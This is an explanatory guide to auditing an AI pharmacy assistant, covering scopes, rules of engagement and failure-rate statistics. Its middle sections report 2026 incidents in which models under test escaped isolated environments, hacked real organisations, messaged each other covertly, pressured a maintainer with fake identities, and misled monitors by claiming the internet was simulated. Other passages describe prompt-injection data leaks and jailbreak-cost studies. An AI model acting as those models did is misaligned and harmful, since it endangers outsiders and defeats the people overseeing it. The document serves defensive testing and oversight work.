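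### The choices an auditor has to make

The auditor should first decide whether to test the model or the whole product. A developer may care most about the model, but customers use only the product. If the auditor tests the bare model through the developer's programming interface, finding A can't appear, because there is no order-lookup tool to misuse. Finding B might appear in both places. If it appears only in the product, the cause may be the pharmacy's instructions or an outdated medicine leaflet. It is therefore best to test the whole product and, if money allows, repeat a few questions on the bare model.

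The auditor also has to record which version of the product produced each reply. A model's name is not enough. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Claude Fable 5 returned in July with a new filter aimed at a particular jailbreak. An auditor whose notes said only "Fable 5" could not tell whether a reply came from before or after the change. Most of the reporting forms that Longpre and colleagues surveyed make the same mistake and ask for little more than the name. A useful log records at least:

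- the exact time of each request;
- the website or app, the type of account and the region;
- the language, and any special mode, such as extended thinking;
- the model identifier, if the product or the deployer reveals it.

The pharmacy can supply the identifier and dated copies of its own instructions, and can promise not to alter them during the test, but it can't guarantee that the developer won't change the model or its filters. As a partial check, the auditor can send the same set of control questions every day and compare the replies. With fifty questions a day, the auditor would usually notice if refusals jumped from 10% to 40% overnight, but could easily miss a rise from 10% to 20%. If something changes, the auditor should report the results from before and after the change separately.

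Exemptions for the auditor can also change the product being tested. In a conventional test, administrators sometimes set their alarms to ignore the testers' machines, which does no harm unless the alarms are part of the test. An AI developer might agree not to suspend the auditor's account, which would be helpful. But if it also turned off the filters for that account, the auditor would be testing a product that no customer uses. The scope should distinguish exemption from suspension from exemption from filtering.

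The next choice is which languages and groups of users to cover. An assistant that is careful in English may be less careful in Vietnamese, and only a test in Vietnamese would reveal it. The pharmacy's records are a sensible place to start, since they show who its customers are and which languages they use. Pregnant women, older people who take several medicines, and parents asking about a child all need different doses or warnings from the average adult. But each added language or group multiplies the number of questions, so an auditor with a fixed budget has to ask each question fewer times.

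Testing an assistant's tools can involve other companies. OpenAI's safety bounty requires anyone who tests MCP, a protocol that connects models to outside tools, to respect the third parties' terms of service. If the pharmacy's assistant checks deliveries with a courier that hasn't agreed to the test, the pharmacy could feed the assistant invented courier messages, some with hidden instructions. This would show how the assistant handles hostile text without involving the courier.

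Finally, the auditor has to divide the effort between testing attacks and testing ordinary use, including whether the assistant fails to answer questions it should. Oathout and colleagues count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, and they write four versions of one topic to check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Refusals also matter to a pharmacy, since a parent who can't get dosing information from the assistant at midnight may guess the dose.

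### The scope for the pharmacy's assistant

Suppose the pharmacy hires an auditor for ten working days. The auditor will use the live website with test accounts that contain invented prescriptions. The developer has agreed in writing not to suspend these accounts and will leave its filters on. The pharmacy will not change its instructions or leaflets until the test is over. The pharmacy and the auditor sign the following scope.

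| Layer | Behavior | What counts as a violation | Exclusions | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-lookup tool and customer records | Reveals one customer's data to another | A single reply to one test account that contains another account's details | Deliberate searches for real customers' records | 600 |
| Model, instructions and leaflets | Gives wrong dosing advice, or none, to a customer who asks in good faith | A dose above the leaflet's maximum for the person described; no mention of a leaflet warning that applies to a condition or medicine the customer named; no dose although the leaflet gives one | Tone and style; questions that the pharmacy reserves for its pharmacists | 2,400 |
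| Refill tool | Acts without the customer's consent | A refill that the assistant orders, changes or cancels without confirmation | Real accounts; the payment company's and courier's systems | 300 |
| Connected documents | Follows hidden instructions | Any action that a planted instruction requested and the customer did not | Planting text where real customers would see it | 400 |
| Model and filters | Helps a customer who states an intention to poison someone | Any dose or method that would help | Dangerous subjects unrelated to medicines | 300 |
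| Whole product | Changes during the test | None; these are the daily control questions | None | 500 |
| Any of the above | Repeats of a suspected violation | As in the relevant row | As in the relevant row | 500 |

Almost half of the test's 5,000 queries are about dosing because the auditor wants to cover ten medicines, four groups of customers and three languages. This makes 120 questions, and the auditor will ask each one 20 times. If the pharmacy wanted six languages for the same price, the auditor could ask each question only ten times.

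Two pharmacists with no ties to either company will grade the dosing replies separately, and a third will settle disagreements. The pharmacy has approved the behaviors and criteria but will not see the 120 questions in advance, since it could otherwise correct the answers to those questions and no others.

The scope also has a clause for anything dangerous the auditor sees that fits none of the rows. The auditor reports it as an observation, separate from the violations. Without this clause, an auditor who noticed the assistant telling a customer to stop taking insulin might have nowhere to report it. Google and OpenAI have comparable clauses for flaws that their lists don't mention.

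### Scopes that are too narrow or too vague

The pharmacy could have saved money by limiting the test to the order-lookup tool, in English. The auditor would have found the data leak, the pharmacy would have repaired it, and the final report would have listed no open problems. The pharmacy could then have put "independently audited" on its website while the assistant still recommended dangerous doses. The report would have been accurate, but customers would almost certainly have taken the website's claim to mean that the advice was safe. An auditor can reduce this risk by insisting that any public mention of the result also state what the test left out.

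The agreed scope also has gaps. It covers ten medicines, but a pharmacy sells far more, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence about how the system handles the others.

At the other extreme, the two sides could have agreed only that the assistant "must not give unsafe medical advice", without defining "unsafe". Suppose a customer mentions taking a cold remedy and asks how much acetaminophen is safe. The assistant gives the correct daily maximum but doesn't mention that many cold remedies also contain acetaminophen, so the customer may exceed the limit by taking both. The auditor calls this unsafe. The pharmacy answers that the figure was right and that customers should read the packet. Both positions are reasonable, but by then each side also has an interest in the outcome, because the auditor wants findings to justify its fee and the pharmacy wants a clean report.

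Under the criteria in the table, the reply is a violation because the leaflet warns against combining the drug with other products that contain it, and the customer named one. The pharmacy might still think the criterion too strict, but it had the chance to object before it knew which answers would fail.

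## Rules of conduct during the test

The scope lists what the auditor will test, and the rules of engagement govern how. NIST defines these rules as detailed guidelines and constraints on carrying out a security test. They also allow testers to do things the client's policies normally forbid, such as breaking into a server. Testers who want to depart from the rules need new permission, normally in writing, from whoever signed them.

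### The template in SP 800-115

Appendix B of SP 800-115, the guide by Scarfone and colleagues, is a three-page template for rules of engagement. NIST presents it as a starting point, so the parties fill in the details themselves. For the garden shop and the pharmacy, the main entries might look like this:

| Entry | Garden shop's website | Pharmacy's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | The testers, a manager and whoever handles break-ins, all by name | The same, plus a pharmacist who can judge a dangerous answer and a contact at the developer |
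| Hours | Evenings, when few customers place orders | Spread across the day, at about 500 queries a day |
| Equipment | The testers' machines and software | Test accounts, and any model the auditor uses to write or grade questions |
| Allowed techniques | Database commands in the order-tracking box; no changes to stored files | Questions, false claims about who is asking, and planted documents that only test accounts can reach |
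| Data handling | Encrypted storage, then deletion on an agreed date | The same, with separate rules for real customers' data and for dangerous text |
| Incidents | Stop if the site fails or a real intruder appears | Also stop if the assistant acts on anyone outside the test |
| Reports | Short daily reports, with serious flaws reported at once | The same |

The incident entry needs the most detail. It should list the conditions for halting the test, the people to call, and the steps for restarting. NIST recommends that testing stop until the organization has dealt with the incident and approved a restart, although in many cases only work on the affected systems has to stop.

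### No harm, modest traffic and a named contact

The rule against harming real users applies unchanged to the pharmacy, but the auditor may break it in unfamiliar ways. A refill for an invented patient can still reserve real tablets, and staff may pack them. The template has an entry on what testers must do afterwards with files they created. The pharmacy's auditor should likewise list every order, account and planted document, and remove them all at the end.

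Limits on traffic also make sense for both kinds of test. The security firm Praetorian's standard terms, *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing*, allow one password attempt per hour on each of a client's domain accounts, presumably to avoid locking employees out. The pharmacy's audit has 5,000 queries over ten days, or about one a minute in an eight-hour day, which should put little load on a website. The bigger concern is that the developer may cap requests from the pharmacy's account, in which case the auditor's queries and the customers' would count toward the same cap.

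NIST suggests testing a live site in the evening. This is less suitable for an AI model, because a pharmacy that switches to a cheaper model at busy times would get better results at midnight than at noon. Auditors can avoid this problem by sending questions slowly throughout the day.

A named contact matters most when the auditor finds something serious. Under the NIST guide, testers who gain administrator rights on a critical system should tell that person immediately. The auditor should report Finding A, the data leak, in the same way. The pharmacy can repair its order-lookup tool at once without changing the instructions and leaflets it promised to leave alone.

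Finding B, the unsafe dosing advice, is harder to handle. Customers may receive a dangerous dose that evening, but adding a warning to the assistant's instructions would change the behavior the auditor is still measuring. The pharmacy could switch off dosing answers for the public and keep the old version running for the test accounts, which would protect customers and let the auditor finish. If it can't run both versions, it should make the change for everyone and accept a less complete audit, because customers come first.

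### Stopping once the flaw is proved

The minimum-exploitation rule requires testers to stop once they have proved a flaw exists. The garden shop's tester, for example, stopped after exposing one stranger's order. A second order would have exposed another customer without strengthening the proof. The NIST template does not include this rule, but the parties can add it to the list of allowed activities. Bounty programs such as Anthropic's already have a version of it.

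For a model, a second attempt does provide new evidence. One dangerous answer proves that the assistant can give such an answer, but the pharmacy also needs to know whether this happens once in 20 conversations or once in 2,000. An auditor who stopped at the first bad answer could never say. (How many repeats that takes is a matter for the next section.)

The auditor can repeat an attempt without exploiting the flaw further. Asking a dosing question 20 times harms nobody if only the auditor reads the answers. For finding A, the auditor can repeat the attempt between test accounts. If a real customer's record turns up anyway, the auditor should stop and report it before continuing. Repeating finding A is harder for an uninvited researcher, who would need a consenting friend with a prescription.

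Fixing the number of repeats in advance is sensible, because otherwise the auditor may keep going until the system gives an alarming answer. The auditor can still stop early if the remaining repeats would not change anyone's decision, for example if 18 of the first 20 answers from the pharmacy's system are dangerous.

The rule also conflicts with the need to show that harmful output is accurate. Pharmacists can check a dose against the leaflet, but nobody can test a method of poisoning by using it. Asking the assistant for more detail would produce more of the material that the test is meant to prevent. If an expert corrected the answer in writing, the audit file would contain more accurate instructions than the model gave.

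A toxicologist could instead read the answer and record only whether it would help a poisoner, with a reason that leaves out the details. Readers of the report would have to trust this judgment, which would be easier if a second toxicologist graded the answer separately. The developer can also check the original answer if it logs the conversation.

### Illegal and hazardous output

NIST wants testers to encrypt sensitive data, keep it away from everyday networks and limit access to people who need it, because a list of weaknesses would show an attacker where the client's systems are vulnerable. The same precautions suit dangerous output, but the risk lasts longer because a workable poison recipe stays dangerous after the developer has fixed the model. The garden shop's database command, by comparison, became useless when the shop repaired its site.

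The ordinary test log is a bad place for dangerous replies. NIST wants a step-by-step record of what testers did, partly so they can answer accusations that they caused damage. The pharmacy's auditor can log the time, the account, a reference number and the grade, and keep the dangerous reply in a separate encrypted file that two or three people can open. The auditor shouldn't paste the reply into another company's model for grading unless the pharmacy and the developer have agreed to that.

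The rules should also cover deletion. Some organizations bar outside testers from the data once they have submitted the final report, and NIST says a member of the organization's own staff should then verify that the data has been wiped. If the pharmacy had every reply wiped at that point, nobody outside the company could recheck the grades in a dispute. The auditor could keep the ordinary replies for an agreed period, with any real customers' details removed, and destroy the hazardous ones as soon as the experts have finished with them. Copies may remain in the pharmacy's and the developer's logs, which the auditor can't delete, so the rules should cover those copies as well.

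Some output, most clearly sexual images of children, is illegal to possess, and a client's signed authorization doesn't make it lawful. An auditor should never try to produce such material without specific legal authority. If it appears unexpectedly, the auditor should stop, avoid copying it or sending it to anyone for a second opinion, and immediately get legal advice on how to report it.

### When the system under test can act on outsiders

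All of these rules apply to the people who run the test. That is enough for a website, which takes no actions that affect third parties during the test. But an AI agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, may send messages, create accounts or attack other computers.

In 2026 several organizations found that models under test had done this. Those tests differed from an audit of the pharmacy's assistant because developers and a government institute were measuring how well models could hack, using models with reduced safeguards, some of them unreleased. But anyone who audits an agent with web access, or uses one to carry out the audit, has to consider the same danger.

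#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The agreed boundary in OpenAI's test was technical. OpenAI (2026) describes a highly isolated environment whose only intended outside link was an internal service for installing software packages. Several models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers.

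Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident. The agents were supposed to work separately but found a way to exchange messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed during the incident came from those 198.

An internal team at OpenAI noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On July 5, after an outage, the company opened a security incident, and it later resumed testing on a rebuilt service. The people who led that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it on its own systems and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later, and on July 21 the company publicly acknowledged that its models were responsible.

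Hugging Face then published a 23-page report, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI released a full technical report on August 26, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation the same day. OpenAI also told the software's vendor about the flaw and said it would notify the owners of other services where its models had used exposed credentials.

#### Anthropic's review

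OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, Claude broke into the systems of real organizations. In the most serious incident, it accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data.

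The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment. The prompt also did not limit where Claude could look for the hidden data.

Neither company noticed the three incidents at the time, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic began its review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. It had identified all three by July 24, notified Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27, and disclosed them publicly on July 30. The two organizations it had managed to reach by then had not detected anything themselves.

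In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, largely because Claude kept saying that the internet was simulated. But after further experiments, it concluded that Claude had discounted considerable evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless. It published the transcript it found most worrying and gave METR wide access for an independent investigation.

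This revision affects what the rules should contain. If an open connection had been the only fault, closing it would have been enough.

#### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI meant the agents to stay within their task, which was to attack a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, nobody had specifically told the agents to leave the wider internet alone or not to deceive people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits.

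AISI counted 19 actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent used fake identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

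AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28, three days after the behavior began. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI notified GitHub, where much of the activity took place, and published its report on August 4. It had found no real-world harm from the behavior, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

#### What the failures had in common

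Ciaran Martin, founding chief executive of the NCSC, thinks people have lumped together different failures. Scientific American quotes him as saying that what they had in common was a lack of monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring." His criticism fits Anthropic's case best. AISI did have general network monitoring, though it wasn't designed to watch the test. At OpenAI, staff saw warning signs weeks before the intrusion, but the people handling the July 5 incident did not have all the relevant information. Monitoring is of little use if the person who sees a warning can't stop the test or doesn't know whom to tell.

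### The conditions Anthropic placed on outside testers

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. It resumed them with a set of conditions for every organization that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists them:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the tester checks this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope.
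- Before the real test, the model tries to escape from the environment under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- The tester confirms that the task is solvable, because agents that face an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it.
- Every prompt states the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries.
- A monitor that has been given the scope watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model breaks the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

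Anthropic wants prompts to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". The statement "You do not have internet access" can be false, as it was in Anthropic's own tests, and the model may then mistake real systems for simulated ones.

These conditions don't apply to customers who use models with their normal safeguards, so Anthropic wouldn't impose them on the pharmacy's auditor. They also assume that the tester controls the environment and can read the model's reasoning. An outside auditor of a deployed agent can usually do neither, so it has to rely on the deployer for some of the protection.

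### Rules for auditing an agent from outside

**The boundary should be enforced technically as well as stated in the instructions.** Instructions seem to help, but they are not enough. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, although that result doesn't separate the effect of the two. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created AISI's test in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. In a similar simulation by Anthropic, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models still did so about 30% of the time.

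AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests.

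Strict isolation makes a test less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access in its experiment because real attackers have it, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which also tests models, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American. An auditor of a shopping agent has a similar problem, since an agent that can't reach any shops is not the product customers use. As a reasonable compromise, the deployer could let the test accounts reach only a short list of sites whose owners have agreed, plus imitation sites that the auditor controls.

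Invented names also need checking. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the fictional target's name matched a real company's web address, and Claude attacked the real company. If the pharmacy's assistant could email doctors about refills, the invented doctor on a test prescription would need an email address belonging to the auditor.

**The auditor should watch the test live.** An outside auditor can't normally read the agent's reasoning, but this is less of a handicap than it sounds. Anthropic tested monitors that reviewed its models' reasoning after the fact, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's talk of a simulation misled the monitor too. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behavior reliably. The pharmacy should therefore show the auditor every message, order and outside connection from the test accounts as it happens,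 because an auditor who sees only the chat window may not learn about an email until the recipient complains.

**The test needs a way to stop and someone with the authority to use it.** Closing the chat may not end a task the agent is running in the background, so the pharmacy needs a switch that cuts off the agent's tools, and both sides should try it before the first query. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. In a ten-day audit of a pharmacy's assistant, where a pause would do almost no harm, the auditor could stop first and investigate afterwards. The rules should also require an explanation of what happened before anyone restarts the test, since OpenAI resumed its own tests in July without a full one.

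**The rules should require notice to affected outsiders.** Anthropic's conditions for testers don't mention this, although Anthropic did notify outsiders. The NIST template covers notice within the client's own chain of command, which made sense when only the client's systems were likely to be harmed. Someone whose system an agent has entered needs to know what the agent reached, when, and which passwords to change, well before anyone has worked out why the agent did it. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to give notice. One day seems a fair target for a first notice, even an incomplete one.

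The parties should decide in advance who sends that notice. They should also check the auditor's nondisclosure agreement, which NIST mentions as a common requirement for outside testers. If the agreement has no exception for affected third parties, the auditor might need the pharmacy's permission to warn someone its assistant has harmed.

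## Showing that a flaw is real and how often it occurs

A security tester shows that a flaw is real with a proof of concept, a working demonstration that anyone with access can repeat. The garden shop's tester would hand over the web address and the database command. A programmer at the shop would enter the command once and see a stranger's order, which is enough to confirm the flaw even if the programmer doesn't trust the tester.

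One transcript from the pharmacy's assistant is much weaker evidence. Suppose the auditor sends the pharmacy a conversation in which the assistant recommends a dangerous dose for a child. An employee asks the same question and gets a safe answer. The employee can't tell whether the error is rare, the developer has changed the model since, or the auditor left out an earlier message that caused the problem.

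The auditor must therefore write a procedure that others can follow and report the number of attempts, the share that went wrong and an interval for the true rate. *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends running each question several times and stating the uncertainty in the results. Nine countries and the European Union developed the guide, which covers automated tests of what models can do, not red-teaming or tests of how models tend to behave, but this advice suits an audit just as well.

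### How often finding B occurs

The auditor first noticed finding B, the unsafe dosing advice, in replies to questions that parents might ask in English about a child. To measure how often it occurs, the auditor uses 200 of the 500 queries that the scope reserves for repeats. The auditor asks ten questions, one for each medicine, 20 times each, always in a new conversation. The pharmacists judge 12 of the 200 replies (6%) dangerous.

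Another 200 attempts might produce 9 dangerous replies, or 16. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that works well for rare events, gives a range for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.06), n is the number of attempts (200), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The resulting interval is about 3.5% to 10%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

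At a rate of 6%, a reviewer at the pharmacy who tries ten times has a 54% chance (0.94^10) of seeing no dangerous reply, and needs 49 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. "We couldn't reproduce it" is therefore a weak answer to finding B unless the pharmacy also reports how many times it tried. If parents have 50,000 such conversations a month, the same rate means 3,000 dangerous replies, with an interval of roughly 1,700 to 5,100.

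That projection assumes the ten questions resemble what parents ask. If all 12 dangerous replies came from one question, the assistant gets that question wrong 60% of the time, and the pharmacy should check the information it gives the model about that medicine. If they were spread across all ten, the cause is probably more general. The auditor should therefore report the count for each question as well as the total.

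Asking ten questions 20 times each also tells us less about other questions than asking 200 different ones would. A common correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of repeats per question and r measures how alike the replies to one question are, from 0 to 1. With 20 repeats and an r of 0.1, the 200 attempts are equivalent to about 69 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 2.4% to 14%. The narrower interval is still valid for these ten questions.

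The International Network warns that models may behave differently if something in the input suggests a test, and an auditor who sees only the replies can't rule this out. Questions written like a worried parent's message, with typos and irrelevant details, are less likely to suggest a test than questions that read like a pharmacology exam.

### Attackers who try again

A parent usually asks once, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A safeguard that fails on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts.

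Real attempts are often not independent. Suppose an attacker has 100 prompts, of which one always works and 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one prompt at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of succeeding, while an attacker who sends each prompt once is certain to succeed. Attempts within one conversation also affect each other, because the model's earlier refusals become part of its input. Attackers learn from their failures, which raises their chances, but the developer may close their account after the tenth attempt.

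The share of requests that succeed at least once in several attempts is easy to confuse with the success rate per attempt. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a study by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues sent 360 harmful requests to four models, ten times each, without using any attack. They counted a request as answered if at least one of the ten replies was harmful, so a request that gets a harmful reply on only 7% of attempts has about an even chance of being counted as answered. Grok 4.5 answered 15 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol one each, and Claude Fable 5 none.

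### Why finding A is easier to prove

Finding A, the data leak, is much closer to the garden shop's flaw. The auditor's message includes pasted text containing a prompt injection, and the order-lookup tool returns another account's prescription. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a similar leak in a 2025 contest, where an attack led an agent to disclose another patient's height, weight and diagnoses.

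Suppose the message works in 14 of 20 attempts between test accounts. In the other six, the assistant doesn't follow the instruction to call the tool. Whether the assistant calls the tool is random, but the tool returns the record every time it is called because its code doesn't check who is requesting it. One success proves that this check is missing, and the pharmacy's programmer can then confirm it by reading the code or by sending the tool the same request without the model.

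The exact rate also matters less here because an attacker can keep trying. Even if the message worked only 10% of the time, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. The auditor should still report the result as 14 out of 20, so that a programmer whose first attempt fails knows to try again.

Part of finding B could have an equally simple cause. If every dangerous reply repeats a figure from the same outdated leaflet, the pharmacy can check the leaflet and see that it is wrong without using statistics.

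### What it costs to find an attack

A success rate doesn't measure how much work it took to find the attack. An expert may have needed ten minutes or a month to devise a prompt that works every time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at AISI, Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

FAR.AI expresses this cost in dollars. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues tested the safeguards of the same four models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber attacks. They drew 1,000 candidate jailbreaks at random from over 100 million possible combinations of 67 building blocks, most of them from public sources, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72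 requests in at least one of the five areas.

Running every attack on every request would have taken over two million queries, so the testers worked in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per area. If it worked at least half the time, they tried it on 24 different requests, and if it again worked at least half the time, they ran it on all 72. The later stages are necessary because a weak attack can pass a test of eight requests by chance. An attack that really works 30% of the time has about a one-in-five chance of passing the first stage, but almost no chance of reaching 75% on the full set.

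| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost per jailbreak found | Estimated cost for an attacker who needs only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206, depending on the area; over $14,200 for biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581, depending on the area; over $14,200 for biology |
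| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in every area |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in every area |

Both cost columns refer to random search. The average is simply the money spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The estimate in the last column concerns an attacker who stops at the first one:

cost ≈ price per query × attacks tried before one succeeds × queries per attack

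This attacker also wants proof that the attack is reliable, which takes many queries. Distinguishing an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time takes 103 queries, if the attacker accepts a 5% risk of passing the weaker attack and a 20% risk of rejecting the stronger one. Where the search found nothing, the figure is a statistical lower bound for this search method only.

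The estimate also includes a correction for near-duplicates, much like the one for repeated dosing questions. Ten equally good attacks that overlap by a share r count as 10/(1 + 9r) attacks, or about 1.8 when r is one half. Timm and colleagues reason that ten variants of one idea are harder to find than ten unrelated attacks. This is debatable, because someone who draws at random from a fixed pool is equally likely to hit one of ten working attacks whether or not they resemble each other. The correction makes more sense as a measure of how many ways in would remain after the developer blocked one idea.

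Choices like this change the dollar amounts considerably. If the attacker skips the cheap screen and tests every attack in full, the median estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from $393 to about $3,300. The models' ranking stayed the same in every variation Timm and colleagues tried, so it deserves more trust than the amounts. The amounts also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit.

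FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is less precise than the paper. FAR.AI writes that Grok's cyber safeguards cost just $24 to break. This is evidently the average per jailbreak found, since the paper estimates $206 for an attacker who needs only one. FAR.AI also writes that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every area, but the paper counts attacks that work in only one area and reports no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

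The effort an attack takes is not a useful measure for Finding B, because a parent gets the dangerous reply without trying. For Finding A, the auditor should record how many wordings it tried and how long the search took. If the auditor found the leak in four hours, almost anyone who wants to see a celebrity's prescriptions could find it too.

### Newer results from Gray Swan

Newer models have come out since FAR.AI's test. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has these results for models it added in November 2026:

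| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of breaking the chemical safeguards within 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and within 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. This is consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for an earlier GPT model, because a universal jailbreak has to work on most requests in an area, while a break in Gray Swan's sense can be one harmful reply to one request. Gray Swan also collects attacks from public contests, where people can adapt to a model's replies, whereas Timm and colleagues deliberately left out methods that adapt.

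In Gray Swan's contest of November 16 to 27, the break rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Such averages depend heavily on who is attacking. In one set of contest figures on the tracker, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, but only 1,179 of them achieved a break. FAR.AI found the same effect with Grok 4.5, where 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's.

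Success rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. For the 2025 contest, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, while The Decoder gives an average success rate of 12.7%. Both figures may well be correct, but they presumably have different denominators.

### Errors that distort the rate

Two pharmacists would each need 40 hours to grade the audit's 2,400 dosing replies at one minute per reply, so an auditor may prefer to use a model. FAR.AI used an automated grader and compared its results with 600 human labels. The grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

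With the same error rates, a grader of finding B would flag about 9 of the 12 dangerous replies and 4 of the 188 others. The total of 13 looks reassuringly close to the truth, even though nearly a third of the flagged replies are false alarms. For rarer flaws the result is worse. If the true rate were 1%, the grader would report about 3%, mostly false alarms. An auditor who knows the error rates can correct for them:

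true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

However, the error rates are estimates. FAR.AI's 95% interval for false alarms runs from 1.1% to 4.4%, and that uncertainty alone would put the corrected rate for finding B between about 3% and 7.5%. It is simpler to have a pharmacist read every flagged reply and a random sample of the rest.

Human labels can also be wrong. FAR.AI's staff relabeled the 84 replies on which the grader and the human labels disagreed, without seeing the earlier verdicts, and changed 18 of the human labels. They did not recheck the replies on which the grader and the human labels agreed, so any shared errors would have remained, and the relabeling could raise the grader's score but not lower it.

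Because the grader has a high miss rate, the leaderboard's counts of universal jailbreaks are likely to be too low, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge. If the misses were spread evenly, which they probably aren't, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. Timm and colleagues argue that the undercount doesn't affect comparisons between models. That is hard to confirm for the strongest ones, because the 200 labeled replies from Claude and GPT models, both older versions, contained no real jailbreaks for the grader to miss.

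Cherry-picking can produce a misleading rate even if every grade is correct. The audit's 2,400 dosing queries fall into 12 sets of 200, one for each combination of customer group and language. If the true rate were 3% in every set, there would be about a one-in-five chance that at least one set drew 12 or more dangerous replies. An auditor who reported only the worst set could make the assistant look twice as dangerous as it is. The auditor therefore measured finding B again with new queries.

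An auditor who tries 50 wordings and reports the one that fails most often makes a similar mistake. The International Network's guide recommends refining a test on one set of questions and taking the final result from another, and calls failing to do so one of the most common and serious errors. The pharmacy could also cherry-pick, by choosing questions its assistant handles well. Anthropic admits that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built.

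Different settings can make two results impossible to compare. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index for models, compares closed models running on their developers' own services with open models running locally without safety filters. This is a fair imitation of what a determined attacker would do, but a gap between two scores may come from the filters rather than the models.

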